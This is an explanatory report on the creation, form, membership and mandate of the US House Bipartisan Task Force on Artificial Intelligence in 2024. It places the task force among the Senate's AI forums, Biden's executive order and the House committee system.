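# The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence: its creation and mandate in February 2024

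## AI policy in Washington before the task force, 2023 to February 2024

The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives, twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, who spent much of 2024 working out what Congress should do about artificial intelligence (AI). Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries announced it on 20 February 2024. By then the Senate had finished a much-publicised series of meetings on AI, and President Joe Biden had signed a long executive order on it. House members had introduced many AI bills and held a number of hearings, but their leaders had no common plan.

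### How the House handles a bill

Any member of the House can introduce a bill. The Speaker, who leads the majority party and presides over the chamber, refers it to the standing committee that House rules make responsible for its subject, known as the committee of jurisdiction. Standing committees are permanent panels that can hold hearings, amend bills and send them to the full House, but most bills never get out of committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2018), the committee's chair has the main say over which bills get any attention. A bill that gets out of committee still needs the majority's leaders to give it a vote on the House floor. It then needs the Senate's agreement and, normally, the president's signature.

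House rules describe committee subjects in broad terms, so several committees can have a claim to one bill. The Speaker then names a primary committee and can send the bill to others too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*. AI bills often fall under several committees. A November 2023 proposal for AI cooperation among the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) went to the Foreign Affairs, Armed Services and Intelligence committees. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told TIME in *How a New Bipartisan Task Force Is Thinking About Artificial Intelligence* that he had once counted seven committees in Congress with a claim to some part of information technology. In his view, this meant Congress had no real information technology committee, because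 no committee's members and staff worked on the subject full time.

The House can also create a select committee, usually a temporary one, by passing a resolution that defines its powers. In 2007 it created one on energy independence and global warming, one of two temporary select committees that the Congressional Research Service (2008) listed for that Congress. A caucus is a much looser, voluntary group of members with a shared interest and no formal power over bills. The House already had an AI caucus, which had 32 members in February 2023. That month, Goba (2023) wrote in *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* that the group informally advised on AI questions that came up in committees and did some teaching of colleagues.

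### ChatGPT, the Speaker's briefing and the Senate's forums

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent answers to almost any question. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had gone back to university for a master's degree in machine learning, told Goba that ChatGPT had surprised even him. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was working on a bill to create a national commission on AI regulation. The press soon began to portray Congress as behind on AI.

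Lenhart (2024), a former House technology policy adviser, thought that story too simple. In *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*, she pointed out that members already had dozens of relevant proposals, including privacy and competition bills from the previous Congress. She complained that lawmakers treated the chatbots as wholly new and started from scratch, while the older bills got little attention.

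Kevin McCarthy, the California Republican who was then Speaker, wanted members to study AI before they wrote laws about it. In late April 2023 he brought in two professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, to brief members of both parties. He told Fox News that it did not matter what committee a member sat on. McCarthy had earlier asked MIT to adapt a course on AI and quantum computing, which it was already teaching to generals, for members of the House Intelligence Committee and others, and the briefing grew out of that project. He also criticized Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, saying that someone who still used a flip phone should not be talking about what to do in AI. Schumer had just outlined a plan for outside experts to review AI systems before their release.

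Schumer went ahead anyway, and in June 2023 he announced a set of policy objectives called the SAFE Innovation Framework. He argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough and promised a series of "AI Insight Forums". Three senators joined him as hosts, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group and gave much the same reason as Foster had in the House, that AI did not fall neatly to any single committee. They planned to bring experts to the whole Senate and try to find where senators agreed. They meant this to complement the work of the committees, which would still write the bills.

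They held nine forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023, on subjects including the workforce, elections, copyright and national security. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 22 guests at the first forum, among them Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and records that more than 65 senators listened. The hosts kept the press out and did not let the other senators ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Around 60 per cent of the guests that day were well-known figures from large technology companies.

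The guest lists varied widely after that. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum came from unions. At the last forum, on national security, Miller found two civil society groups and one union among 21 guests, with the technology and defence industries heavily represented. The eighth forum dealt with catastrophic risk, and Schumer opened it by asking 17 guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI ending in disaster. Madry, by then OpenAI's head of preparedness, was one of them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the people with money in the industry.

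These sessions produced few clear results in 2023. At the first one, every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI, but this did little to settle what that role should be. Axios (2023) judged that December that Congress was not much closer to showing how it would handle AI than it had been six months earlier. Rounds said it was now up to the committees. The working group published its roadmap in May 2024, three months after the House had set up its own task force. In it, the group asked Senate committees to take up AI subject by subject and backed federal spending of at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation.

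The forums also drew criticism in the House from Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Science Committee. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, Lucas (2023) accused the senators of making "an end run around the normal committee process" by meeting big technology companies in private. He was partly defending his committee's jurisdiction, but his concern about openness was reasonable. His complaint also shows that a House leader who copied Schumer's method could expect objections from his own committee chairs.

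### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions that the order assigned to over 50 federal bodies. The actions covered eight areas, including safety, competition, workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Many required agencies to produce reports, guidelines or plans by a deadline. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely.

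The order's firmest requirement for private companies concerned the most powerful models. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training, their testing and who owned the data, and anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The initial threshold for models was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Researchers cited by Harris and Jaikaran estimated that no model had yet reached it and that OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just short, so the requirement applied mostly to future systems.

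A president can tell executive agencies how to use powers Congress has already given them, but he cannot give them new powers, appropriate money or stop a successor from undoing his orders. Biden's order shows these limits. He based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, an old law about industrial supplies for national defence. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presented the order to the House as a further step in a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from 2015. Biden could only encourage the independent regulators to act. *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed his reliance on executive power to Congress's failure to agree on legislation. A successor's power to undo the order mattered most, because President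 Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

House Democrats welcomed the order. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, applauded it the same day, but she added in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Reacts to Biden Administration Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that Congress would have to fund the science agencies and consider further regulation. Republicans were less enthusiastic, though not uniformly hostile. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said at a November hearing that the order imposed unnecessary and duplicative burdens. She wanted a less restrictive approach, but FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce Chair Critiques Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2023) reports that she agreed with Biden that a national data privacy law should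 come first. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, praised the order at the same hearing for holding developers to account.

The fullest exchange took place on 6 December 2023, before a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee. Its chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, noted that Biden had used extraordinary emergency powers to make companies report. She also said, in a point that seems to have mattered more to her, that the order mostly had agencies deal with particular high-risk uses of AI and left the underlying technology alone. She liked the parts on recruiting AI experts but doubted that agencies would meet their deadlines. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat, called the order essential. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told them both that the executive branch could not finish the job without Congress, since agencies would need money, staff and flexibility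 to carry out some 150 requirements (House Oversight Committee, *White House Policy on AI*, 2024).

### Why the House lagged

The usual explanation for the House's slow start on AI is the fight over the speakership, which TIME said was partly responsible. On 3 October 2023, eight Republicans joined the Democrats to vote McCarthy out. According to International IDEA's *United States of America* (2023), the rebels objected to his deals with Democrats to avoid a government shutdown and a default on the national debt. The House's work stopped for three weeks while it had no Speaker. On 25 October, five days before Biden signed his order, it elected Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican.

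The three weeks without a Speaker in October 2023 only partly explain why House committees got no AI bill to the floor that year. They could not do so during the vacancy, but they had not done so before it and did not do so afterwards. Committees could still hold hearings without a Speaker. TRP's *Federal Activity Tracker* (2024) lists sixteen House hearings on AI in 2023, and four of them took place during the vacancy, on 18 and 19 October.

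Nor was there any shortage of bills, although the counts differ a great deal:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence* | Bills in Congress with a focus or provisions on AI, January to June 2023 | at least 40, none enacted |
| Mintz (2023) | Bills in Congress that mention AI, to September 2023 | over 100 |
| Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) | AI-related federal bills in 2023 | 181, of which one passed |
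| TRP | Selected House bills in 2023 | 17 |

The counts differ mainly because some counters defined an AI bill more loosely than others. All of them found far more proposals than laws. TRP's short list is the most useful for studying the House because it includes sponsors and committees. Nine of its seventeen bills had sponsors from both parties, so a lack of bipartisan sponsorship cannot be the main reason they stalled. The seventeen bills went to eight committees in total, which fits Foster's complaint better than the speakership explanation, although the list is too short to be conclusive.

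Fox News reported in February 2024 that none of the many AI bills introduced over the past year had reached the House floor for a vote. That was true of standalone bills, but some AI measures became law as part of the annual defence act for 2024. Lenhart highlights a competition for tools to detect and watermark AI-generated content, and a requirement that the Defense Department assess its AI against a testing framework. These measures were modest and did not set rules for the wider industry.

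The Senate was further along than the House, but by less than the publicity suggested. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, reported that the Senate had held more than 30 committee hearings on AI by February 2024 and that three AI bills had moved through committee. All three came from Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and none was comprehensive. Members of both chambers were still undecided about whether to regulate AI yet or hold off for fear of slowing American companies. Johnson made his own leaning plain in May 2024, when he said that overregulation would stifle innovation and competition (Axios, 2024).

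At the start of 2024, Johnson had shown interest in AI without committing himself. In January he met Altman at the Capitol. Johnson told reporters that AI had unlimited potential and some dangers, and that Congress had a role in "figuring all that out". Altman said they had discussed how to keep the benefits and reduce the risk while making sure the United States did well. Johnson did not answer when Fox News asked the next day whether he had any follow-up plans. The leaders of the House Financial Services Committee had started their own AI working group the day before Johnson and Altman met.

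Federal agencies and states were moving faster than Congress. In January 2024 a robocall imitating Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary, and in February the Federal Communications Commission declared calls with AI-generated voices illegal. The Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check whether foreigners were using their data centres to train AI, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). States passed 38 AI laws in 2023, by Stanford HAI's count. In February, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill to require safety tests for powerful AI systems. He said he would have preferred a single federal law, but Congress had "not even come close" to passing one.

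## Choosing the form of the body and its members

According to Fox News, the task force came out of discussions between Johnson and Jeffries. They announced it in a joint press release from Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024), which named a chair, a co-chair and 22 other members, and promised a comprehensive report. The release did not mention a House resolution, a budget or a power to subpoena witnesses.

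### A body without a vote of the House

The House almost certainly never voted to create the task force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Committees No Longer Standing* lists only one body for the 118th Congress, a different task force that investigated the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. According to *House Practice*, the U.S. House of Representatives' guide to its procedure, task forces have no formal authority unless the House itself establishes them. That passage is about task forces inside committees, but it should apply at least as strongly to a group that two leaders picked outside the committee system. The Congressional Research Service (2025) classes task forces as informal groups, along with caucuses, and leaves them out of its account of House committees. Legally, the AI task force was closer to the existing AI caucus than to any committee. Unlike the caucus, it had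 the backing of both leaders, who had chosen its members and expected a report from them.

House leaders have long used task forces. Oleszek (1999), in *The Use of Task Forces in the House*, explained that Speakers typically created them on their own authority as party leaders, and that aides to the chair and members usually did the staff work. He thought they were useful for problems that did not fit within one committee's jurisdiction, which is how Foster saw information technology. Most served a single party, but a few in the late 1990s were bipartisan, including those on the Hong Kong transition and the choice of a House chaplain.

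Committee chairs tended to resent leadership task forces. In 1991 Dan Rostenkowski, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Ways and Means Committee, complained that "this task force disease has become contagious". House Democrats then adopted a party rule that gave committees at least five legislative days to review any bill from a leadership task force. Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker in 1995, picked eight members to draft Medicare legislation outside the normal committee process. Johnson and Jeffries gave the chairs less to resent, because their task force would produce a report and, as GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* noted, would not write legislation.

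Informality also let members meet in private, and they held their first meeting behind closed doors in Johnson's office. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the group, said in Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI* that he wanted members to feel comfortable asking questions that might expose "a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". He expected more traditional hearings to follow. He also dropped the usual practice of running meetings by seniority and party. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the task force, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025) that this made for "a pretty collaborative environment". This format was probably a good way for politicians to learn a technical subject. But Lucas had criticized the Senate for meeting technology companies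 in private, and closed sessions in the House were open to the same complaint.

### What the leaders could have created instead

A select committee was the obvious alternative. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 118th Congress (2023-2024)* (2023), the House had already set up a select committee and a select subcommittee by separate resolutions in the 118th Congress. A select committee cannot investigate without specific authority from the House, and it may have no power over bills. The Congressional Research Service's *House Ad Hoc Select Committees with Legislative Authority* found only four temporary select committees in 35 years that could send legislation to the House.

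House rules also allow the Speaker, with the House's approval, to refer a matter to a special ad hoc committee that includes members from the committees of jurisdiction. This less familiar kind of committee would have closely resembled the AI task force, except that it could have reported a bill.

Five months later, Johnson and Jeffries chose a much stronger form for the Task Force on the Attempted Assassination of Donald J. Trump. A gunman had wounded Trump at Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024. Ten days later, *Speaker Johnson and Leader Jeffries Announce Bipartisan Task Force* (2024), from Speaker Mike Johnson's office, set out plans for an inquiry with seven Republicans, six Democrats and subpoena power. The House approved it the next day by 416 votes to 0, according to the task force's *About the Task Force*.

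The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1367* (2024) gave the task force investigating the attempted assassination of Donald Trump the authority of a standing committee. Its chair could issue subpoenas after consulting the senior Democrat, and the House paid for its staff and expenses. Other committees had seven days to hand over their records on the shooting.

This example weakens the argument that a vote on AI would have taken too long, because the House could create a powerful body in one day if both leaders wanted it. But the assassination task force had a much narrower subject. It took over the committees' pending investigations of one event, while a similar body for AI would have taken work from many committees at once. Subpoenas also mattered less for AI policy, since Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman had all come to the Senate's first forum by invitation.

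The Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress is a closer comparison, because its job was to study a subject and make recommendations. The House created it in January 2019, by 418 votes to 12, to examine how Congress worked. The Congressional Research Service's *House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2020) describes a body of six Democrats and six Republicans that received no bills and could not issue subpoenas, but could recommend that a standing committee do so.

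The committee had a budget of $487,500 for its planned first year and a further $912,500 for 2020. By April 2020 it had held 16 hearings, and the House had passed a resolution based on its recommendations by 395 votes to 13. That success is only partly relevant to AI, because the House can change its own procedures without the Senate or the president. Still, the committee shows that the House could have given an evenly split study group a budget and formal hearings without giving it control of any bills. Obernolte and Ami Bera, a California Democrat on the task force, later said they would like their own group to become a select body, according to the Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI* (2025).

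Ted Lieu, who became co-chair of the task force, had originally wanted outside experts to do the work. In June 2023 he joined Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, in introducing a bill to create a national commission. His office's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023) described a commission of experts from civil society, government and industry who would review existing policy and develop a risk-based framework.

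The U.S. House of Representatives' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) provided for 20 commissioners, ten appointed through each party. The president would choose eight, including four from lists supplied by the opposing party's leaders in Congress. The four party leaders in the House and Senate would choose three each. Commissioners could have technical, civil society, industry or government backgrounds, but no one background could supply a majority. The commission would hire its own staff and could request information from federal agencies. It would have no subpoena power, so if it could not get documents or testimony, it would have to notify the relevant congressional committees.

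Such a commission would have brought in more expertise than Congress had among its own members. But creating it required a new law, and LegiScan's *US HB4223* (2023) records no action on the bill after its referral to Lucas's Science Committee on the day it was introduced, although five of its eleven sponsors were Republicans. The timetable was also slow: if the bill had become law on the day Johnson and Jeffries announced the task force, the commission's final report could have come as late as April 2025, three months after the 118th Congress ended. The sponsors seem to have expected concern about delay, because they stated in the bill that Congress could still legislate on AI while the commission worked.

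| Body | Speed | Staff and money | Powers | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI task force | Leaders named all members on the day of the announcement | No budget in the announcement; such groups usually rely on members' aides | Study and recommend | No end date in the announcement; reported in December 2024 |
| Trump assassination task force | House vote one day after the announcement | Paid staff and expenses | Those of a standing committee, including subpoenas | Until ten days after its final report, due 13 December 2024 |
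| Modernization committee | First meeting almost ten weeks after the House vote | House staff and a budget | Hearings and recommendations; no subpoenas or bills | One year planned, four in practice |
| National AI Commission (proposed) | Needed a new law, then up to 60 days to meet | Its own staff | Reports and requests to agencies; no subpoenas | A little over two years |

Speed was an advantage for the AI task force. TIME pointed out that its members would have to move quickly if they wanted federal legislation before the presidential election became Washington's main concern. But Johnson and Jeffries could have announced the group in February and asked the House for a budget afterwards. Johnson may have preferred to avoid a vote on a deal with Democrats so soon after Republican rebels had removed McCarthy over such deals. The lopsided votes for the other two bodies suggest that he could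 have won that vote.

### What an even split changes

The majority party normally holds more seats on a U.S. House committee, roughly in proportion to its strength in the chamber, so it can adopt a report without any votes from the minority. The House occasionally makes exceptions where it considers bipartisan work essential. The best known is the Ethics Committee, which has five members from each party.

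The AI task force was evenly split between the parties. A majority of the full membership would take 13 votes, so neither party could approve a report alone. The announcement did not set a voting rule, which left the members to decide how much agreement they needed.

The House had been stricter with the Modernization committee, requiring two-thirds of its members to approve the final report. Because the parties had equal seats, the required eight votes out of twelve had to include at least two from each party. In its report to the House, the committee credited its bipartisan record partly to that rule and the equal seats.

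An even split also lets either party block what it dislikes, so members may settle for recommendations too general to offend anyone. That risk was perhaps smaller on AI than on older partisan issues. All eight members TIME interviewed in February 2024 were worried about AI-generated fakes in elections. Their disagreement over whether powerful future AI could threaten humanity's existence did not follow party lines. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Beyer both wanted the group to spend some time on that possibility, while Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, thought the attention to it was distracting people from harms AI was already causing.

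Johnson gave up very little by agreeing to equal seats, because the task force could not advance a bill and Republicans still controlled the committees and the floor. When he and Jeffries set up the inquiry into the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, which had subpoena power, Republicans kept a one-seat majority.

### Who got the seats

| Republicans, named by Johnson | Democrats, named by Jeffries |
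|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (California), chair | Ted Lieu (California), co-chair |
| Darrell Issa (California) | Anna Eshoo (California) |
| French Hill (Arkansas) | Yvette Clarke (New York) |
| Michael Cloud (Texas) | Bill Foster (Illinois) |
| Neal Dunn (Florida) | Suzanne Bonamici (Oregon) |
| Ben Cline (Virginia) | Ami Bera (California) |
| Kat Cammack (Florida) | Don Beyer (Virginia) |
| Scott Franklin (Florida) | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (New York) |
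| Michelle Steel (California) | Haley Stevens (Michigan) |
| Eric Burlison (Missouri) | Sara Jacobs (California) |
| Laurel Lee (Florida) | Valerie Foushee (North Carolina) |
| Rich McCormick (Georgia) | Brittany Pettersen (Colorado) |

Seven of the 24 members, including the chair and co-chair, represented California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta are based. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Hakeem Jeffries's office, lists the same 24 members, so the group kept its full membership to the end. In it, Lieu said the members had a wide range of political views.

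Johnson said he wanted people with AI expertise who also represented the relevant committees. Obernolte met both requirements. He had a master's degree in AI from the University of California, Los Angeles, and had started a video game company, FarSight Studios, at 20. He sat on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, both of which handled AI issues, and he had worked on data privacy in the California assembly.

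Lieu had studied computer science and political science at Stanford. He sat on the Judiciary Committee's internet subcommittee. Foster had programmed neural networks, the kind of system behind modern AI, while working as a physicist at a particle accelerator in the 1990s. Beyer was still working on his master's degree.

DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (2024) noted that many members already belonged to the AI caucus, where Eshoo was a co-chair and Beyer a vice chair. Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* said every member had some AI expertise, which seems overstated if it means technical training. Many were more likely chosen because of their committee seats or earlier work on a particular use of AI.

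Besides Obernolte, the Science Committee supplied Foushee, Bonamici and Stevens, according to *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (2024), from Valerie Foushee's office. Foushee was the senior Democrat on the oversight subcommittee that Obernolte chaired, so the two had already worked as counterparts.

Several members also had experience with health care. The California Hospital Association pointed out that Eshoo was the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce's health subcommittee and that Steel sat on the Ways and Means health subcommittee. Bera had been a doctor and Sacramento County's chief medical officer. Pettersen belonged to the Financial Services Committee's AI working group and had introduced a bill on bank scams that use AI.

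Foster told TIME that this spread of committees was partly deliberate, and he hoped it would help the House make progress on issues that no single committee covered. Members came from twenty committees, according to the task force's December 2024 report. But they could not make commitments for their committee chairs, and neither Lucas of Science nor McMorris Rodgers of Energy and Commerce was on the task force. Any bill from its work that fell under their committees would still need their support.

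## What the task force was asked to do, and its place among the committees

According to the release from the Speaker's office, Johnson and Jeffries asked the task force to explore how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI innovation while "considering guardrails that may be appropriate" against current and emerging threats. The members would also "seek to produce" a comprehensive report containing guiding principles, forward-looking recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. They were to consult the committees of jurisdiction as they developed the proposals.

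The charge gave more weight to American leadership than to guardrails. The members had to work out how Congress could "ensure" that leadership, but they only had to consider guardrails. They could have considered legal limits on AI, recommended none, and still met the charge.

Johnson and Jeffries set no deadline. On the day of the launch, Johnson's office did not immediately answer when Courthouse News Service asked how long the group had to report (*House stands up new task force to tackle AI policy issues*, 2024). None of the members who spoke to TIME could say either. The leaders also gave no list of topics, which left the members free to choose but makes it hard to say what they should have covered. As one would expect of an informal body, the leaders gave the group no power to write or advance bills.

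### Different readings of the charge

The leaders' statements in the announcement left much open. Johnson wanted Congress to consider carefully what guardrails "may be needed". Jeffries said that certain guardrails "must be put in place to protect the American people" and wanted ordinary people to share the benefits of AI fairly. Obernolte promised the most, a report detailing "the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" to protect consumers and encourage investment. Lieu said only that Congress had an essential role and that the work would be neither quick nor easy.

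By the time the task force had held its first meeting, Johnson had moved closer to Jeffries, and both leaders accepted, at least in public, that there should be some limits on AI. Johnson told Fox News that there was a sense "across the board" that AI needed some guardrails, and that the task force, which had 24 members, would work out what they were. He added that he did not want regulation to stifle innovation or hinder the free market.

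Journalists disagreed about whether the group would produce legislation. Reuters reported that it would "explore potential legislation", The Washington Times (2024) wrote that the House had launched it "to develop legislation", and GZERO Media said that it would not write legislation. Reuters was closest to the mandate, because the leaders had asked for policy proposals without specifying whether they wanted general ideas, finished drafts or something in between. GZERO was right that the task force itself would not write legislation, but its members could still introduce their own bills, and several did.

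*Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) treats Obernolte's line about regulatory standards as the task force's purpose. That goal is harder to meet than the one Johnson and Jeffries set.

### A framework by the end of the year

Obernolte gave many of the details that the leaders had left out. He told Fox News that the group's "number one task" was to issue a report by the end of 2024 detailing a regulatory framework for AI. The framework would have several "pillars" based on the members' concerns. At their first meeting, the members discussed election deepfakes, unfair bias, intellectual property, and whether the government should license AI broadly or give more power to its existing regulators.

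On 5 March Obernolte told an audience on Capitol Hill that he wanted a framework on which Congress could "hang various pieces of legislation", according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. He said the purpose of the task force "is not education", which he left to the AI caucus. He expected "a bunch of bills every year for the next 10 years". He did not want a single large law like the European Union's AI Act, because he thought the next big advance in AI would force the Europeans to start over.

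He said Congress would soon have to choose between creating a new bureaucracy for AI and leaving it to the existing regulator of each field, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medicine. He clearly preferred the second approach, known as sectoral regulation. He also called reducing harm to society and consumers the "North Star" of the effort, putting more weight on guardrails than Johnson had. He thought some harms needed attention soon, while Congress could take longer over those it did not yet understand.

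The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and any bill that had not passed by then would expire. Beyer had told TIME in February 2024 that he was optimistic about getting "meaningful things done in this calendar year" and onto Biden's desk. But the task force's report was not due until the end of the year, so any bills meant to pass in 2024 had to advance before it was finished.

Obernolte seems to have seen this. In September he said that the task force had recently discussed 13 AI bills that it was "considering getting behind", MeriTalk reported. He thought all of them could become law that year. His top priority was the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data.

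Obernolte would have liked to publish the report sooner, but he and Lieu wanted Johnson, Jeffries and every member of the task force to approve it. The charge did not require unanimity, which would make the report harder for either party to dismiss but also allowed one unhappy member to hold up a proposal.

### Who should handle AI in the House

Foster had wanted a more permanent solution to seven committees claiming parts of information technology. In The Hill's *Illinois Democrat calls for new committee focused exclusively on information technology*, he pointed out that the sector had overtaken financial services as a share of the economy, yet no standing committee was devoted to it. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on technical subjects until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. Foster was then leading an earlier AI task force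 inside the Financial Services Committee, so he had experience studying AI within one committee's jurisdiction.

His argument is more convincing for some AI problems than for others. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage, the members who oversee banks probably know more about the relevant law than a technology committee would. But a general-purpose chatbot can be used in banking, medicine and schools at once, so if the work is split by sector, there is no obvious committee to handle its safety testing.

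Johnson and Jeffries put members of many committees into one group to try to get some of the benefits of a single committee without creating one. They did not say whom the members had to consult on the committees of jurisdiction, or what would happen if a chair objected. Members needed to consult the chairs for practical reasons as well as out of courtesy, because chairs could ignore any bill they disliked.

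When the task force delivered its report in December 2024, Hakeem Jeffries's office described all of it as "developed in consultation with committees of jurisdiction". The same sentence listed principles and recommendations but not the "bipartisan policy proposals" mentioned in the February announcement. The change in wording may only reflect loose drafting. Still, at least one recommendation called for further work by a committee. According to The Washington Times (2024), the task force wanted "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons and urged the Armed Services Committee to take the lead in holding hearings.

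### What the committees were already doing

The Financial Services Committee had its own AI working group before the task force existed. Patrick McHenry, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the committee, and Maxine Waters of California, its senior Democrat, set up the group in January 2024 with six members from each party. French Hill was the lead Republican and Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts the lead Democrat, according to Lynch's office, and the two organised a visit to MIT for some of their colleagues.

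The group held six roundtables, which committee staff summarised in the House Financial Services Committee's *AI Innovation Explored* (2024). Two were with federal regulators, who generally said that a company using AI still had to obey anti-discrimination law. The other four dealt with capital markets; housing and insurance; lenders and other financial firms; and national security. Staff concluded that the committee should play a "leading role" in overseeing AI in finance and housing. McHenry and Waters drafted a resolution on the committee's importance in the field. Staff mentioned the task force only briefly, alongside Schumer's forums.

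Hill and Pettersen sat on both groups, so the task force could draw on what the working group had learned. Unlike the task force, the working group included McHenry and Waters, and McHenry could schedule a hearing or a vote on anything it recommended.

Energy and Commerce kept control of data privacy, which McMorris Rodgers wanted Congress to settle before it regulated AI. Obernolte was also working on privacy legislation, but he told the audience in March that he was doing so outside the task force because privacy affected a much larger part of the market. The division was sensible, though it removed one of the main legal questions about AI from the task force's remit.

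Darrell Issa, another task force member, chaired the Judiciary subcommittee responsible for intellectual property, on which Lieu also sat. The subcommittee had been holding hearings on AI and copyright since May 2023.

The Committee on House Administration dealt instead with the House's own use of AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) reported that House offices were using AI to draft letters to constituents, prepare talking points and summarise long documents. More than 200 staff from over 120 offices had taken part in an advisory group on these tools. The committee planned to publish further updates through 2024. None of this involved rules for companies, so it was unlikely to cause conflict with the task force.

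The Science Committee's work overlapped most directly with the task force's plans. It handled bills on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 11 September 2024 it approved nine bills by voice vote, eight of them mainly about AI. DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024) names the main sponsors of each bill, and six of the nine had a task force member among those sponsors. Some of those members also sat on the Science Committee, so they might well have introduced the same bills without the task force.

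One of the nine bills came from Obernolte and Lieu, with Lucas and Lofgren as co-sponsors. It would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law and a new name. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, Lucas presented it as the work of "our two AI Task Force Chairs". He had attacked the Senate for going around the committees, but he was willing to help the House task force when its leaders brought a bill through his own committee.

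Even so, the committee argued over the details. Lofgren disliked the new name and thought the bill's $10 million was far too little. Haley Stevens, who was on the task force, agreed that the funding was too low and offered an amendment to remove the funding section, then withdrew it. Lucas said he did not want to "hand over a blank check".

### Scalise and the Republican chairs

Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the Republican majority leader, had a large say in which bills reached the floor, and he was sceptical of new AI laws. In June 2024 he met Republican committee chairs and the Republican members of the task force to discuss them. *AI regulation hits a wall in the House* (Axios, 2024) cites someone in the room as saying that House Republicans would not support bills that created agencies, required licences, funded research and development or burdened new developers. They also opposed Biden's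 executive order and the Senate's roadmap.

Scalise told Fox News that there was "no consensus right now" on AI legislation. He accused supporters of new rules of trying to "solve a problem that doesn't exist", though he was open to filling specific gaps in the law. Hill agreed and wanted Congress to look at AI sector by sector. Obernolte said the meeting had gone well and that Scalise had made clear his position on licensing and new agencies. He planned to bring Scalise a short list of "easy, basic bills" that could pass that year.

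Lieu was less diplomatic, telling Axios he was surprised by "how unfamiliar Majority Leader Scalise is with the work of our bipartisan taskforce". In his view, the group was doing exactly what Johnson had asked by focusing on national security and keeping the country competitive.

Scalise's objections did not rule out everything the task force wanted. Obernolte already preferred existing regulators to a new agency, and Todd Young, one of the Republican senators behind the roadmap, said he and Scalise agreed on that point. But four months into a project meant to find agreement between the parties, one party's leaders and members had met separately to discuss what they would support. After that, the task force's Democrats could still argue for stronger guardrails, but they had little reason to expect a House vote on them in 2024.

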